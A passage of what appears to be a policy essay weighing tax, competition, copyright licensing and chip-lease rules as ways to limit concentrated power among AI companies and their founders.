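| Public compute and access rules | Help small users more than frontier developers | Could open private user records | Give researchers somewhere else to work |
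| Competition law | Too slow for one chip generation | Can stop archives from merging | Can examine deals that hire away a start-up's leaders |

Gains on shares are harder to tax than researchers' pay, from which employers withhold income tax. An American founder owes no tax on a gain until she sells, can borrow against the shares in the meantime, and may leave them to heirs who will never owe tax on the gain she made. Taxing large gains at death, or when an owner borrows against the shares, would close much of this gap. Moving abroad helps Americans avoid tax less than it helps others, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges rich people who give up citizenship. But taxes on wealth would not limit the power the Anthropic founders get from their special voting share, which could be worth very little on paper. Limiting that kind of power requires a rule about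 votes, such as an expiry date for special shares after a company goes public.

In case the courts decide that AI training needs permission, legislators could set a standard fee in advance, as American law has done for recordings of published songs since 1909. Start-ups could then train on the same terms as established companies, and no archive owner could demand a higher fee. The fee might be much too high or too low, and it wouldn't give competitors access to the records that AI companies collect from their own users. The Google ruling, in which a court ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, offers a model for those records. Sharing users' chatbot conversations would raise much harder privacy questions.

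For compute, the most dangerous power is the ability to cut a customer off. A tax on SpaceX's profits would not stop it from taking back the chips it leases to Anthropic at 90 days' notice. A law could require large chip owners to give competitors a year's notice before ending a lease, which would leave time to find other chips in all but the worst shortages. Owners would charge more for such leases or keep more chips for themselves, so the rule would work only if enough other suppliers were still willing to rent.
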